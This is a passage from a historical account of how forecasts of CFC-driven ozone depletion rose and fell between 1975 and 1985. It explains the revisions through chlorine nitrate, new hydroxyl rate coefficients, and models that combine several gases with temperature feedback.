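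In January 1975 the US government set up a task force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (IMOS). Its report, *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), came out that June and forecast a maximum ozone loss of about 7 percent after several decades of emissions at the 1972 rate. It also estimated that CFCs had probably destroyed 0.5 to 1 percent of the ozone already, and that past emissions alone would eventually destroy 1.3 to 3 percent. World CFC production grew by only 11 percent from 1972 to 1973, so the choice of base year can explain only a small part of the gap between 7 and 14 percent.

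The task force was reassured that several scientists, working independently, had results within a factor of two of one another. It also argued that models that matched measurements of some gases were likely to be reasonably accurate for gases not yet measured. But every model could omit the same reaction, as the early aircraft forecasts had, and neither kind of agreement gave much protection against that error.

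The report acknowledged that the models could be wrong in this way. They might lack sinks for chlorine that would "decrease, but probably not eliminate" the calculated loss. Measuring ozone could not test the forecast soon, because natural variations were so large that a human effect would have to reach 5 to 10 percent and last several years before anyone could be confident of it. The task force therefore gave top priority to finding Cl and ClO in the stratosphere.

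### How chlorine nitrate got left out

Within a year, chemists had found that these forecasts lacked chlorine nitrate, an important reservoir formed when ClO combines with NO2. Molina and Rowland had not mentioned it in 1974, but they had given a general reason to ignore molecules like it. When two radicals combine, the product usually absorbs light at long wavelengths, which are plentiful in the stratosphere. Sunlight would break it apart very rapidly and free both radicals, so it could never hold much chlorine. No laboratory data suggested otherwise, and Hudson noted that nobody had studied the reaction that forms chlorine nitrate before the recent work.

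In 1976 Rowland, Molina and a co-worker measured how strongly chlorine nitrate absorbs light. They found that it would survive for hours in stratospheric sunlight, which is long enough to matter. If J is the fraction of chlorine nitrate that sunlight splits each second, formation and splitting balance when

k [ClO] [NO2] [M] = J [ClONO2], and so [ClONO2] / [ClO] = k [M] [NO2] / J.

Suppose there is enough NO2 to capture a typical ClO molecule within an hour. If sunlight split chlorine nitrate in three minutes, there would be one molecule of it for every 20 of ClO, and a modeler could safely leave it out. If it takes three hours, there are three molecules of chlorine nitrate for every one of ClO.

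### Why one reservoir lowers the forecast so much

Chlorine nitrate has a double effect because ClO and NO2 both take part in the slow steps of their catalytic cycles. Together the two cycles destroy ozone at the rate

2 [O] (k₁ [ClO] + k₂ [NO2]),

where k₁ is about six times k₂. Imagine that CFCs add 100 molecules of ClO to a small parcel of air. Counting each NO2 as one unit of destructive power, they add 600 units. If half of them were locked up in a reservoir made only of chlorine, such as hydrochloric acid, 300 units would be left. If the same 50 combine with NO2, the parcel also loses 50 units of nitrogen chemistry that was destroying ozone before the CFCs arrived. The net addition is 250. Once more than six-sevenths of the added chlorine is tied up in this way, the pollution slows the destruction of ozone in that parcel.

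This simple count leaves out other reactions, but it shows how adding one reservoir could greatly reduce a forecast without changing the amount of chlorine. The effect also varies with height. Chlorine nitrate needs a third molecule to form, so it forms faster in denser air. Sunlight splits it at all altitudes, but faster higher up (Rowland 1991, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*). Chlorine nitrate therefore gave less protection near 40 kilometers, where the models predicted the largest percentage losses, and more lower down, where most of the ozone is.

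The size of the correction depended on details that chemists did not yet know. Modelers assumed that sunlight splits chlorine nitrate back into ClO and NO2. In that case, forming and splitting it has no net effect on ozone. The National Academies later wrote out a different possibility:

- Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
- NO + O3 → NO2 + O2
- ClO + NO2 + M → ClONO2 + M
- ClONO2 + sunlight → Cl + NO3
- NO3 + sunlight → NO + O2
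- net: 2 O3 → 3 O2

Here chlorine nitrate takes part in its own catalytic cycle, which does not need free oxygen atoms. Chlorine nitrate still keeps chlorine and nitrogen out of the faster cycles, but this cycle destroys some ozone each time the compound forms and splits in this way.

An early experiment cast doubt on the usual assumption that ultraviolet light first splits chlorine nitrate into ClO and NO2. In *The mechanism for ultraviolet photolysis of gaseous chlorine nitrate at 302.5 nm*, Smith, Chou and Rowland (1977) reported that for each photon absorbed, four molecules of chlorine nitrate disappeared, leaving one of oxygen, two of chlorine gas and two of N2O5. They concluded that these amounts did not fit the assumed first step. Hudson listed the products of the first step among the things that laboratories still had to establish.

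Modelers also had to treat day and night separately, because daily averages put too much chlorine in the reservoir during the day and made the calculated ozone loss too small.

### The Academy's report

The National Academy of Sciences had appointed a panel on atmospheric chemistry in March 1975, and the federal task force expected its findings within about a year. The panel needed longer because it had to redo its calculations to include chlorine nitrate as a new reservoir. The Academy released two reports on September 13, 1976. The panel wrote one on the chemistry, and its parent committee wrote the other, the National Research Council's *Halocarbons, Environmental Effects of Chlorofluoromethane Release* (1976), which also covered climate, living things and possible controls.

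The committee forecast that ozone would eventually fall by about 7 percent if emissions continued at the 1973 rate. Hoffmann and Klauder give the central value as 7.5 percent in their description of how the Academy worked out its error range. Both figures are about half the loss calculated with the Livermore model the year before. Kaufman (1977) wrote in *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* that the size and timing of the loss were similar to what Rowland and Molina had predicted. That agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to, because the earlier predictions did not include chlorine nitrate.

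The loss would grow by about 0.1 percent a year at first and take roughly 50 years to reach half its final size. If emissions stopped, ozone would keep falling for about a decade as CFCs already in the lower atmosphere rose into the stratosphere. The loss would peak at about one and a half times its size on the day emissions ended, and ozone would then take another 50 to 75 years to recover to its level on that day.

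The committee called it "relatively certain" that the true figure lay between 2 and 20 percent. Hoffmann and Klauder explain that the Academy meant this as a 95 percent range, and list three sources of error: a factor of 1.05 for emissions, 1.7 for air movement and 2.5 for chemistry. If these errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and the combined factor is about 2.9. Dividing and multiplying 7.5 percent by 2.9 gives roughly 2.6 and 22 percent, close to the published limits. Chemistry accounts for most of the width. With no error in emissions or air movement, the range would still run from 3 to about 19 percent.

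The committee stated that its range did not allow for possible flaws in the basis of the calculation. Its examples were essential reactions that chemists had not yet recognized, unexpected ways of removing CFCs in the lower atmosphere, and faults in treating the atmosphere as a single column. The chlorine nitrate discovery had just shown that an unrecognized reaction could change a forecast by about as much as the largest factor on the Academy's list. The 95 percent figure therefore applied only if the model contained the right processes, and the committee did not estimate how likely that was.

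In January 1977 NASA held a workshop for which modelers had run their models with the same inputs, including emissions at the 1975 rate. Hoffmann and Klauder report that most of the results were very close, showing a 60 percent loss of ozone near 40 kilometers, a gain of about 10 percent near 25 kilometers, and a 5 to 9 percent loss in the total column. But a scientist named Murcray had analyzed the stratosphere for chlorine nitrate and set an upper limit below the amount these models predicted. If the models were storing too much chlorine as chlorine nitrate, they were probably also underestimating the ozone loss.

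NASA's panel also revised the rate at which chlorine nitrate forms, which tended to lower the forecast. At the same time, modelers improved their treatment of day and night and of light scattered within the atmosphere, and this offset the change. The forecast column loss stayed close to the Academy's figure partly because these corrections canceled, so the agreement was poor evidence that the forecast was converging.

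The Academy's committee judged that some regulation of CFCs was almost certain to become necessary, but advised against starting immediately. It allowed up to two years for further research, and recommended that in the meantime products containing CFCs carry labels and the government obtain the legal powers it would need. According to Kaufman, the committee estimated that each year of delay would add about 0.1 percent to the ozone loss. Two years would add about 0.2 percent, which looked small beside an uncertainty range of 2 to 20 percent, and the committee expected research already under way to reduce that uncertainty.

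## 1977 to 1981: revised hydroxyl chemistry moves two forecasts in opposite directions

In 1977 the Livermore model put the eventual ozone loss from CFCs at 7 percent. Two years later it gave 19 percent for the same emissions, and two years after that 5 percent. Over the same period the forecast for aircraft exhaust went from a loss of ozone to a gain and back to a loss. Johnston and colleagues give the results at the main turning points, as percentage changes in the ozone column at steady state:

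| Year of calculation | CFC-11 and CFC-12 released at 1974 production rates | Nitric oxide released at 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | | −10 |
| 1975 | −14 | |
| 1977 | −7 | |
| 1978 | | +4 |
| 1979 | −19 | |
| 1981 | −5 | −7 |
| 1984 | −4 | −12 |
| 1985 | −7 | −11 |

Blank cells are years for which they quote no figure. In January 1981, Johnston gave a loss of about 5 percent for that year's aircraft case, so the laboratory may have revised its inputs again in the following months.

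The predicted ozone loss from CFCs fell between 1975 and 1977, after the discovery that chlorine nitrate mattered. From 1977 on, the forecasts for CFCs and nitrogen oxides moved in opposite directions. Johnston and colleagues attribute this mainly to new rate coefficients for the hydrogen reactions, rather than to changes in the chlorine or nitrogen reactions. Hydroxyl frees chlorine but locks up nitrogen dioxide, so a model that calculates more hydroxyl predicts more ozone loss from chlorine and less from nitrogen oxides.

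After the aircraft program ended, modelers tried the lower coefficient for OH + HO2, which raised the calculated amount of hydroxyl. A second hydrogen reaction raised it much further.

### A direct measurement of HO2 + NO

The reaction is

HO2 + NO → OH + NO2.

The reaction of HO2 with nitric oxide (NO) turns HO2 back into hydroxyl. HO2 can also return to hydroxyl by reacting with ozone, but that destroys an ozone molecule. Before 1977, chemists put the rate coefficient of the NO reaction at about 2 × 10⁻¹³ cm³ per molecule per second. In 1977, Hudson's panel made the reaction a top priority for new laboratory work because the existing results were inconsistent with those for two related reactions.

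All the earlier measurements were indirect, because nobody had detected HO2 itself. Chemists had mixed gases in which HO2 could react either with NO or with another HO2, and measured something easier to observe, such as the buildup of a stable product. To calculate a coefficient, they had to assume a full list of the reactions taking place and use a published value for the competing reaction. An error in either would carry over into the result.

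Howard and Evenson (1977), in *Kinetics of the Reaction of HO2 with NO*, observed the HO2 radical directly, using a flow tube about an inch wide and a far-infrared laser. HO2 has an unpaired electron, so a magnetic field shifts the wavelengths it absorbs. They adjusted the field until one of these wavelengths matched the laser's. The radicals then absorbed some of the beam, and they used the drop in laser power to measure the amount of HO2. The instrument could detect as few as two billion HO2 molecules per cubic centimeter.

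This sensitivity let the experimenters start with very little HO2 and add more than a hundred times as much NO, so the HO2 radicals rarely reacted with each other. The experimenters could then calculate the rate coefficient from how steeply HO2 decayed, without knowing its absolute amount.

Howard and Evenson measured the reaction in three ways:

- They followed the disappearance of HO2 as NO entered at different distances from the detector, and got 7.7 × 10⁻¹².
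- They made HO2 from different starting materials and added a gas that removes hydroxyl, so that hydroxyl could not re-form HO2. This gave 8.3 × 10⁻¹².
- They left out the scavenging gas, let HO2 and hydroxyl settle into a steady balance, and measured how fast NO2 accumulated. This gave 8.4 × 10⁻¹².

Their combined value for the rate coefficient was (8.1 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹², about forty times the one in use. They recognized that such a large discrepancy would invite doubt, and looked for errors that could have made the reaction seem too fast. To test whether HO2 was reacting on the wall of the tube, they treated the surface to change the rate at which it removed radicals by a factor of two. The coefficient stayed the same. They also found that more than 98 percent of the reactions produced OH and NO2, as expected for a simple reaction in the gas.

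These experiments were done at room temperature and below 2 torr, far from stratospheric conditions, but later work supported the high value. *Measurement of the rate constant for the NO+HO2 yields OH+NO2 reaction* describes another experiment with a laser and a magnetic field, whose result converts to about 5.8 × 10⁻¹². *Temperature and pressure dependence of the rate constant* reports 8.0 × 10⁻¹² at room temperature, with no change between 70 and 190 torr. Its formula for colder air gives about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ at 220 kelvin, so the reaction is somewhat faster in the lower stratosphere than in Howard and Evenson's tube.

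Johnston later explained why the older values were so low. When chemists mixed HO2 with NO, the reaction produced NO2, and some of the remaining HO2 combined with that NO2 to form peroxynitric acid. At room temperature this acid soon falls apart, but it delays the appearance of NO2 and makes the reaction look slower than it is. The earlier experimenters did not know the acid was there, so they left it out of the reactions they used to interpret their data. Their stated errors covered the precision of their instruments but not this omission, and the models used the resulting low values as parameters.

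The chemical industry helped pay for the new measurement through the Manufacturing Chemists Association's panel on fluorocarbon research. The result greatly increased the ozone depletion forecast from the industry's products.

### Why more hydroxyl raised the CFC forecast

A simple calculation shows how much the new coefficient for HO2 + NO could matter. Suppose there is one molecule of NO for every 3,000 of ozone, and take 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the coefficient of HO2 + O3, a tenth of Hunt's value. With the old coefficient for HO2 + NO, HO2 would react with ozone about 15 times as often as with NO. With the new one, it would react with NO nearly three times as often as with ozone. Counting both reactions, HO2 would return to hydroxyl more than three times as fast as before, so hydroxyl would make up a larger share of the hydrogen radicals.

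To see what this does to chlorine, consider the two fast reactions that convert Cl and ClO into each other in the lower stratosphere:

- Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
- ClO + NO → Cl + NO2

When they balance, kₐ[Cl][O3] = k_b[ClO][NO], where kₐ and k_b are their coefficients. The ratio of ClO to Cl is therefore

[ClO] / [Cl] = kₐ[O3] / (k_b[NO]).

Methane converts Cl to hydrochloric acid, and hydroxyl converts it back. When the two reactions balance, the ratio of Cl to hydrochloric acid is k_d[OH] / (k_c[CH4]), where k_c is the rate coefficient for the methane reaction and k_d is the one for the hydroxyl reaction.

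Multiplying the two ratios removes the chlorine atoms from the equation:

[ClO] / [HCl] = (kₐk_d / k_bk_c) × [OH][O3] / ([CH4][NO]).

In the expression for the ratio of ClO to hydrochloric acid, hydroxyl is in the numerator and NO is in the denominator. Extra hydroxyl also lowers NO, because more of the nitrogen ends up as nitric acid. If hydroxyl doubles and NO falls by a third, the ratio rises by a factor of 2 ÷ (2/3), or 3. As long as hydrochloric acid holds most of the chlorine, the amount of ClO almost triples too, even though emissions and the chlorine coefficients haven't changed.

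The effect can be stronger below 25 kilometers, where nitric acid holds most of the reactive nitrogen, as Wofsy and Logan point out in *Recent Developments in Stratospheric Photochemistry*, a review for the National Academy of Sciences. If the amount of nitric acid stays about the same, doubling hydroxyl halves NO, so ClO increases with the square of hydroxyl and the ratio quadruples.

Johnston describes two calculations by the modeler Rundel and co-workers that differed only in whether they used the coefficients of 1976 or 1978. For the same added chlorine, the 1978 coefficients gave about twice the loss in the ozone column. Nearly all the difference came from the air between 15 and 30 kilometers. With the older coefficients, chlorine slightly increased ozone between 15 and 27 kilometers by storing nitrogen dioxide as chlorine nitrate. With the newer ones, it reduced ozone at every height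 from 15 to 45 kilometers.

Chlorine nitrate, which had made CFCs look less harmful in 1976, now made them look more harmful. Wofsy and Logan explain that with the 1979 coefficients, the main ozone loss in the lower stratosphere came from the hydrogen cycle, in which HO2 reacts with ozone. NO slows this cycle by turning HO2 back into hydroxyl before it can react with ozone, and nitric acid slows it by using up hydroxyl. Chlorine nitrate formation left less nitrogen for both compounds, so the hydrogen cycle sped up and destroyed more extra ozone than was saved by the drop in nitrogen dioxide. Chemists were right to include chlorine nitrate by this time, but the direction of its effect still depended on hydrogen coefficients that were wrong.

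The National Research Council's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Halocarbons* (1979) reflected this chemistry. According to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), the Academy's panel calculated that continued worldwide use of CFCs and related gases would eventually destroy 16.5 percent of the ozone, with half of that loss occurring within 30 years. The Academy's 1976 figure was 7.5 percent. At about the same time, a British government report concluded that scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such estimates to mean much.

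### How aircraft exhaust came to add ozone

Three effects pushed the aircraft forecast the other way. First, hydroxyl converts active nitrogen from the exhaust into nitric acid, which does not destroy ozone. Suppose the nitrogen from an aircraft engine ends up as three parts nitric acid to one part NO and NO2, so that a quarter of it is active. Doubling the hydroxyl makes the ratio six to one, which leaves only a seventh active. This reduces the ozone loss but cannot turn it into a gain, because the remaining nitrogen dioxide still destroys ozone.

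A gain is possible because nitrogen oxides also interfere with the other families. When ClO reacts with an oxygen atom, the chlorine cycle destroys ozone. When it reacts with NO instead, the following happens:

- Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
- ClO + NO → Cl + NO2
- NO2 + sunlight → NO + O
- O + O2 + M → O3 + M
- net: no change in ozone

The last step replaces the ozone molecule lost in the first. Extra NO from aircraft makes this harmless route more common, and some of the extra NO2 binds ClO as chlorine nitrate. NO also limits ozone loss from the hydrogen family. HO2 that reacts with NO does not destroy a second ozone molecule, and the NO2 it produces leads to the replacement of the first. The larger rate coefficient for HO2 + NO strengthened this effect. The revised models also attributed more of the ozone loss in the lower stratosphere to hydrogen and chlorine, so there was more destruction for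 the exhaust to prevent. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a later review of the effects of aircraft, still describes nitrogen oxides both as catalysts that destroy ozone and as a limit on destruction by other catalysts.

The third effect is that the methane smog reactions produce ozone. These reactions depend on HO2 + NO, which Howard and Evenson had found to be forty times faster than chemists had thought. With the faster rate, HO2 made from methane could react with NO, whereas in the earlier models it reacted mostly with ozone.

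All three effects are strongest in the lower stratosphere, so exhaust released at 20 kilometers increased ozone below a certain height and reduced it above. From about 1977 to early 1980, the increase slightly outweighed the decrease in most models.

Rundel and co-workers also calculated how the change in ozone depends on the amount of exhaust. With 1976 chemistry, any release of nitrogen oxides at 20 kilometers reduced ozone, at first in proportion to the amount. With 1978 chemistry, a small release slightly increased the ozone column, and larger ones made almost no further difference, but a very large release still destroyed a great deal of ozone. The protective effects run out because they depend on limited amounts of ClO and HO2 to divert and of methane to supply the smog reactions, whereas the nitrogen cycle that destroys ozone has no such limit.

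Another calculation shows how small the difference between ozone gains and losses could be. Chemists worried that fertilizer would increase emissions of nitrous oxide, the main natural source of nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere. W. H. Duewer of Livermore doubled nitrous oxide emissions from the ground in one model and ran it with three sets of coefficients, keeping the air motions and the list of gases the same. With 1976 chemistry, the ozone column fell by 11 percent, with losses at all heights up to 50 kilometers. With the March 1979 coefficients, it rose by 0.5 percent, because a large increase below 26 kilometers slightly outweighed a large decrease above. With the September 1979 coefficients, it fell by 2 percent. The main change in those six months was a threefold reduction in the rate at which sunlight splits NO in the upper stratosphere, which turned the small net gain into a loss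 by enlarging the decrease higher up while leaving the increase at low altitudes unchanged.

### Two accidental experiments

Two events had put nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, which offered some hope of checking the models. In August 1972 a burst of protons from the sun struck the upper atmosphere near the poles and produced roughly 200,000 tonnes of nitric oxide within days. Near 80°N, a satellite recorded a sharp fall in ozone between about 35 and 50 kilometers that lasted for many days. Johnston estimated that at most of these heights each added molecule of nitric oxide destroyed at least 50 molecules of ozone. In late 1980 a model with up-to-date coefficients reproduced the losses fairly well.

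The proton burst provided good evidence that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in the upper stratosphere, but the models had never differed on that point. The forecasts of 1976 and 1979 differed mainly in their chemistry between 10 and 25 kilometers. After the burst, more ozone disappeared below 32 kilometers than the models of the 1970s predicted, but Johnston thought this the least certain of the conflicts he found between models and observations.

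The nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 were a better match in height, since they left large amounts of nitrogen oxides in the lower stratosphere. In 1973, Chang and Duewer calculated that ozone should have fallen by up to 4 percent in 1963 and then recovered over several years. Other researchers found no such dip in ground-station records. Some concluded that nitrogen oxides do not destroy ozone, and others that any loss was below 1 or 2 percent.

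Johnston tested whether the records could support either conclusion. He took monthly data from seven European stations and calculated what they would have been without the bombs under four assumptions: that the tests had removed 10 percent of the ozone, removed 5 percent, had no effect, or added 5 percent. He then processed all four versions with the same averaging and smoothing that the other researchers had used. All four looked equally natural. Ozone rises and falls on its own over several years by as much as the predicted effect, so researchers could not tell from the bomb tests whether aircraft exhaust would add ozone or remove it.

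### Too much nitric acid

Measurements of other gases were more informative. If the models had too much hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere, they should also have had too much nitric acid there, and by 1980 they clearly did. Johnston compared a two-dimensional model from March 1979 with balloon and aircraft measurements by several groups and found much more nitric acid in the model at all latitudes. The one-dimensional Livermore model gave nearly the same excess at 30°N, so crude treatment of the winds was an unlikely cause.

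The ratio of nitric acid to nitrogen dioxide is a more direct test of hydroxyl. If k is the coefficient for the reaction that forms the acid and J the fraction of it that sunlight splits each second, then at balance

[HNO3] / [NO2] = k[M][OH] / J.

A model with the right k and J but three times too much hydroxyl will produce a ratio three times too large. Near 60°N, the calculated ratio was on average 3 times the measured one between 25 and 35 kilometers, and 4 to 10 times the measured one between 16 and 25 kilometers. These factors are rough because very few flights had measured both gases together.

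The Livermore model also had too much chlorine monoxide (ClO) at 25 kilometers relative to 35. It had about four times as much at 35 kilometers as at 25, while the ratio in six balloon profiles ranged from 6 to 26. Wofsy and Logan later estimated that the models behind the Academy's 1979 report overestimated ClO by more than a factor of ten below 25 kilometers and underestimated NO and NO2 by factors of 2 to 5.

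According to the equations above, too much hydroxyl in the models would produce these errors. The atmospheric scientists McConnell and Evans had pointed this out in 1978 and warned that the mistake could strongly affect the forecasts for both chlorine and nitrogen oxides. In January 1980 Johnston listed several possible causes. The models might be making too many of the energized oxygen atoms that produce hydroxyl from water vapor, or the reaction OH + HO2 might be faster than chemists then thought. The reaction of hydroxyl with peroxynitric acid might also be faster. Its rate coefficient was uncertain by a factor of ten, and at the top of that range it would remove hydrogen radicals from the lower stratosphere faster than any other process. Whatever the cause, he expected the models to return partway to their 1976 behavior, with more ozone loss from nitrogen oxides and less from chlorine.

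He also gave reasons for caution. Six ClO profiles that differed so much could not establish an average to compare with a one-dimensional model. Nobody had measured hydroxyl below 30 kilometers. The mismatch also did not show which coefficient was wrong, and a panel that followed Hudson's rule against adjusting coefficients to fit the atmosphere could not correct any of them until a laboratory reported a new value.

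That rule prevented the forecasts from repeating Hunt's mistake, but it also excluded useful evidence from the headline figure. The evidence on nitric acid, nitrogen dioxide and ClO all pointed to the same error and implied that the CFC forecast was too high. A reader of the 1979 report had reason to expect the 16.5 percent figure to fall, though nobody could yet say by how much.

### The reactions that remove hydroxyl

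The new values came in the summer and fall of 1980. Several laboratories, including Johnston's own, reported that hydroxyl reacts much faster than expected with nitric acid, peroxynitric acid and hydrogen peroxide. Each of these reactions is the second half of a pair that removes two hydrogen radicals and makes water:

- OH + NO2 + M → HNO3 + M, then OH + HNO3 → H2O + NO3
- HO2 + NO2 + M → HO2NO2 + M, then OH + HO2NO2 → H2O + O2 + NO2
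- HO2 + HO2 → H2O2 + O2, then OH + H2O2 → H2O + HO2

Hydroxyl's reaction with nitric acid turned out to speed up as the air gets colder, whereas most reactions slow down. Extrapolating from room-temperature measurements in the usual way would therefore have given too low a rate for the stratosphere. Peroxynitric acid also seemed to form faster and survive sunlight longer than earlier work had suggested, which left more of it to react with hydroxyl. The models had left this acid out in early 1977, but its reaction with hydroxyl now appeared to be one of the main ways the lower stratosphere loses its hydrogen radicals.

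According to Wofsy and Logan, the new coefficients reduced calculated hydroxyl at 20 kilometers by about a factor of three. They acknowledge that this seems a surprisingly large response to modest changes in a few slow reactions, and explain it by comparing lifetimes. At noon in the lower stratosphere, a hydroxyl radical lasts about 10 seconds before it becomes HO2, and an HO2 lasts about 50 seconds before it changes back. A radical survives in one form or the other for more than 500 seconds before a reaction turns it into water. The fast reactions therefore set the ratio of the two forms, while the slow ones set the total. If sunlight produces radicals at a steady rate P and they survive for an average time τ, their number settles at P × τ, so removing them three times as fast leaves a third as many. Howard and Evenson had already corrected the ratio, and the 1980 experiments corrected the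 total.

The other gases responded roughly as the steady-state equations require. NO and NO2 increased by about the same factor of three. Since ClO depends on hydroxyl divided by NO, it should have fallen by about a factor of nine, and calculated ClO fell by nearly a factor of ten. Below 30 kilometers the models now agreed reasonably well with measured NO2 and with the ClO measured in summer, although they still calculated too much nitric acid between 25 and 30 kilometers. The laboratories had measured the new coefficients without reference to stratospheric ClO or NO2, so the agreement on those two gases was better evidence than Hunt's match to the ozone column had been.

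Both forecasts then reversed. According to Johnston, in October 1980 the models went back to showing that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. The Livermore forecast of ozone depletion from CFCs fell to 5 percent.

### A stable part and an unstable part

Wofsy and Logan also identified which part of the CFC forecast had changed. In their model, a rise in stratospheric chlorine from about 2.3 to 11.6 parts per billion reduced ozone by about 6 percent. Most of this loss was above 30 kilometers, where ClO reacts with oxygen atoms and where ozone forms and disappears too quickly for winds to matter much. Results for the region above 25 kilometers had changed little through all the revisions. Forecasts from the late 1970s were high because they included additional losses lower down, where HO2 destroyed ozone rapidly under the 1979 coefficients.

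They also had a reason to reject those additional losses that did not depend on a model of the whole atmosphere. Most of the world's ozone is at high latitudes, where almost none forms. Winds bring it there along sloping paths from the tropics and subtropics, at heights of 20 to 25 kilometers. That source region must therefore make more ozone than it destroys. Production is easy to calculate from measured sunlight and the amount of oxygen. With the 1979 coefficients, calculated losses below 25 kilometers could exceed production, leaving no surplus for the winds to carry away. The new coefficients cut the rate of HO2 + O3 at 20 kilometers about tenfold, which restored the calculated surplus.

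This argument rests on the observed distribution of ozone and on well-known physics, so its main components were available before 1980. Forecasters could have learned from it, much as they did from the nitric acid measurements, that something was wrong with their account of the hydrogen cycle. But Wofsy and Logan published it after the laboratories had found the error.

Their review appeared in the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982). The Academy now forecast a loss of 5 to 9 percent, the same range that Johnston and colleagues quote from the 1981 international assessment. Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) ran that April with the subtitle "Estimates Halved". The new forecast was close to the Academy's 1976 forecast of 7.5 percent, but largely by coincidence. The 1976 calculation used a coefficient for HO2 + NO that was forty times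 too small, which gave too little hydroxyl, and left out the fast reactions that remove hydroxyl, which gave too much. Correcting only the first error had raised the forecast to 16.5 percent, and correcting the second brought it back down.

In 1982, models still disagreed with some observations. Near 40 kilometers, where chlorine does most of its damage, measured and calculated ClO appeared to differ. Models also overestimated NO and NO2 poleward of 45 degrees in winter by a factor of three to five. Wofsy and Logan wrote that this second discrepancy "implies a major defect in our understanding" of the nitrogen oxides, and asked for measurements of ClO and nitric acid in the cold, dark air at high latitudes.

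## 1982 to 1985: fuller models and several gases at once

In early 1984 the National Academies' *Causes and Effects of Changes in Stratospheric Ozone* lowered the Academy's forecast again, putting the eventual ozone loss from CFCs at 2 to 4 percent, down from 5 to 9 percent two years earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered* reported that this was the second time in five years an Academy study had cut an alarming forecast. Science News' *Lower Estimates for Ozone Decrease* (1984) also reported the reduction.

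Two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* reported that the threat from CFCs had come to seem a "non-issue". Rowland told the paper that the CFC industry "jumped all over those low numbers", and Wuebbles said the numbers had given the public and the press "a false sense of security". Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a skeptical magazine article, still listed the low figure among forecasts that had "fluctuated wildly" and said that the Academy had by then concluded that total ozone might increase.

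The 2 to 4 percent figure lasted about a year. For CFCs alone, the models in the 1985 international assessment gave ozone losses of 5 to 9 percent. Small revisions to several rate coefficients explain part of the rise, but the known chemistry was changing less than it had in the 1970s. In the assessment's opening chapter, *Introduction and Science Summary*, Cox, Wofsy and colleagues reported that chemists had found no important new catalytic cycle, radical or reservoir since the previous international assessment. The forecast now depended heavily on whether modelers also included changes in temperature, other gases, larger amounts of chlorine, and differences between latitudes.

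To compare the models, Johnston and colleagues asked several groups to calculate the same cases with the same rate coefficients and sunlight. Any disagreement had to come from the rest of the model, including air motion, boundary values and numerical methods, which each group handled in its own way. Six groups ran one-dimensional models: Livermore, Harvard, the chemical company DuPont, the firm Atmospheric and Environmental Research (AER), a Belgian institute, and the Max Planck Institute in Mainz, West Germany. Three groups ran two-dimensional models.

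### Letting the temperature change

Most earlier forecasts held the temperature of the stratosphere fixed, but by 1985 most of the models could calculate it. When chlorine destroys ozone near 40 kilometers, the air there absorbs less sunlight and cools. The cooling slows some of the reactions that destroy ozone, including Chapman's reaction 4. With the coefficient in the Livermore model, cooling the air from 250 to 242 kelvin slows that reaction by about a quarter.

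In the Livermore model, with CFC emissions held at the 1980 rate, this feedback reduced the ozone loss at 40 kilometers from 63 percent to 56 percent but slightly increased the loss in the whole column, from 7.0 percent to 7.2 percent. A likely reason is that the ozone saved at 40 kilometers absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise have made new ozone lower down.

Across all the one-dimensional models, column losses were about 5 to 7 percent without temperature feedback and 6 to 9 percent with it. Comparing these ranges exaggerates the effect of feedback, because the two largest losses with feedback came from the Belgian and Mainz models, and neither group supplied a fixed-temperature result for this case. Some of the gap between the ranges therefore comes from other differences between the models.

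### Methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide

A forecast for CFCs alone assumes that the rest of the atmosphere stays as it is. By 1983 scientists knew that other gases were changing too. UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1983), from the United Nations committee on the ozone layer, listed the increasing gases that could affect ozone, including nitrous oxide, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and, as the newest addition, methane. Methane was increasing by about 1 percent a year and nitrous oxide by about 0.25 percent. Johnston and colleagues extended these trends by roughly 75 years to get a test case with twice the methane and carbon dioxide and 20 percent more nitrous oxide.

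Carbon dioxide protects ozone without reacting with it. It emits infrared radiation to space, which cools the stratosphere. In the 1985 models, doubling carbon dioxide cooled the air at 40 kilometers by 7 to 9 kelvin. Ozone at that height rose by 9 to 19 percent, and the total ozone column grew by 1.2 to 3.5 percent.

Doubling methane increased the column by 0.3 to 2.9 percent, through three mechanisms:

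- Methane locks up more chlorine, which in the Livermore model reduced ClO by about a quarter near 35 to 40 kilometers.
- The breakdown of methane produces hydroxyl and HO2, which lock up nitrogen dioxide, so the nitrogen cycle destroys less ozone.
- Methane supplies the smog reactions. In the Livermore model, net ozone production between the ground and 18 kilometers rose by about half.

The third mechanism was the least certain because it requires enough nitric oxide at low altitudes, where few measurements existed. With too little nitric oxide, the extra radicals from methane would destroy ozone instead.

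Nitrous oxide works in the other direction. Raising it by 20 percent reduced the column by 1.1 to 2.6 percent.

Modelers then combined the gases. Emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually bring total stratospheric chlorine to about 8 parts per billion, and emissions at twice that rate to about 15. The Livermore model, with temperature feedback, gave these changes in the ozone column compared with an atmosphere without CFCs, in percent:

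| Gases that increase | 8 ppb chlorine | 15 ppb chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs only | −5.7 | −12.4 |
| CFCs, methane, nitrous oxide | −2.8 | −7.2 |
| CFCs, methane, nitrous oxide, carbon dioxide | +0.2 | −4.6 |

The other three one-dimensional models that ran the full combination at 8 parts per billion gave changes of 0, −1.4 and −5.2 percent. In these models, even the sign of the change depended on which gases rose along with CFCs.

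The total column could stay nearly constant while ozone at different heights changed substantially. The Los Angeles Times described a Livermore case in which ozone fell 30 percent in the upper stratosphere and rose 10 percent lower down, where there is more of it, for a net column loss of 2 percent. Kaufman, who helped lead the 1985 comparison, told the paper that forecasts of this kind rested on "a precarious balance" between the two. In 1982 the National Academies had already complained that research had focused too narrowly on the total column. Moving ozone from one height to another could affect the climate even if the total did not change.

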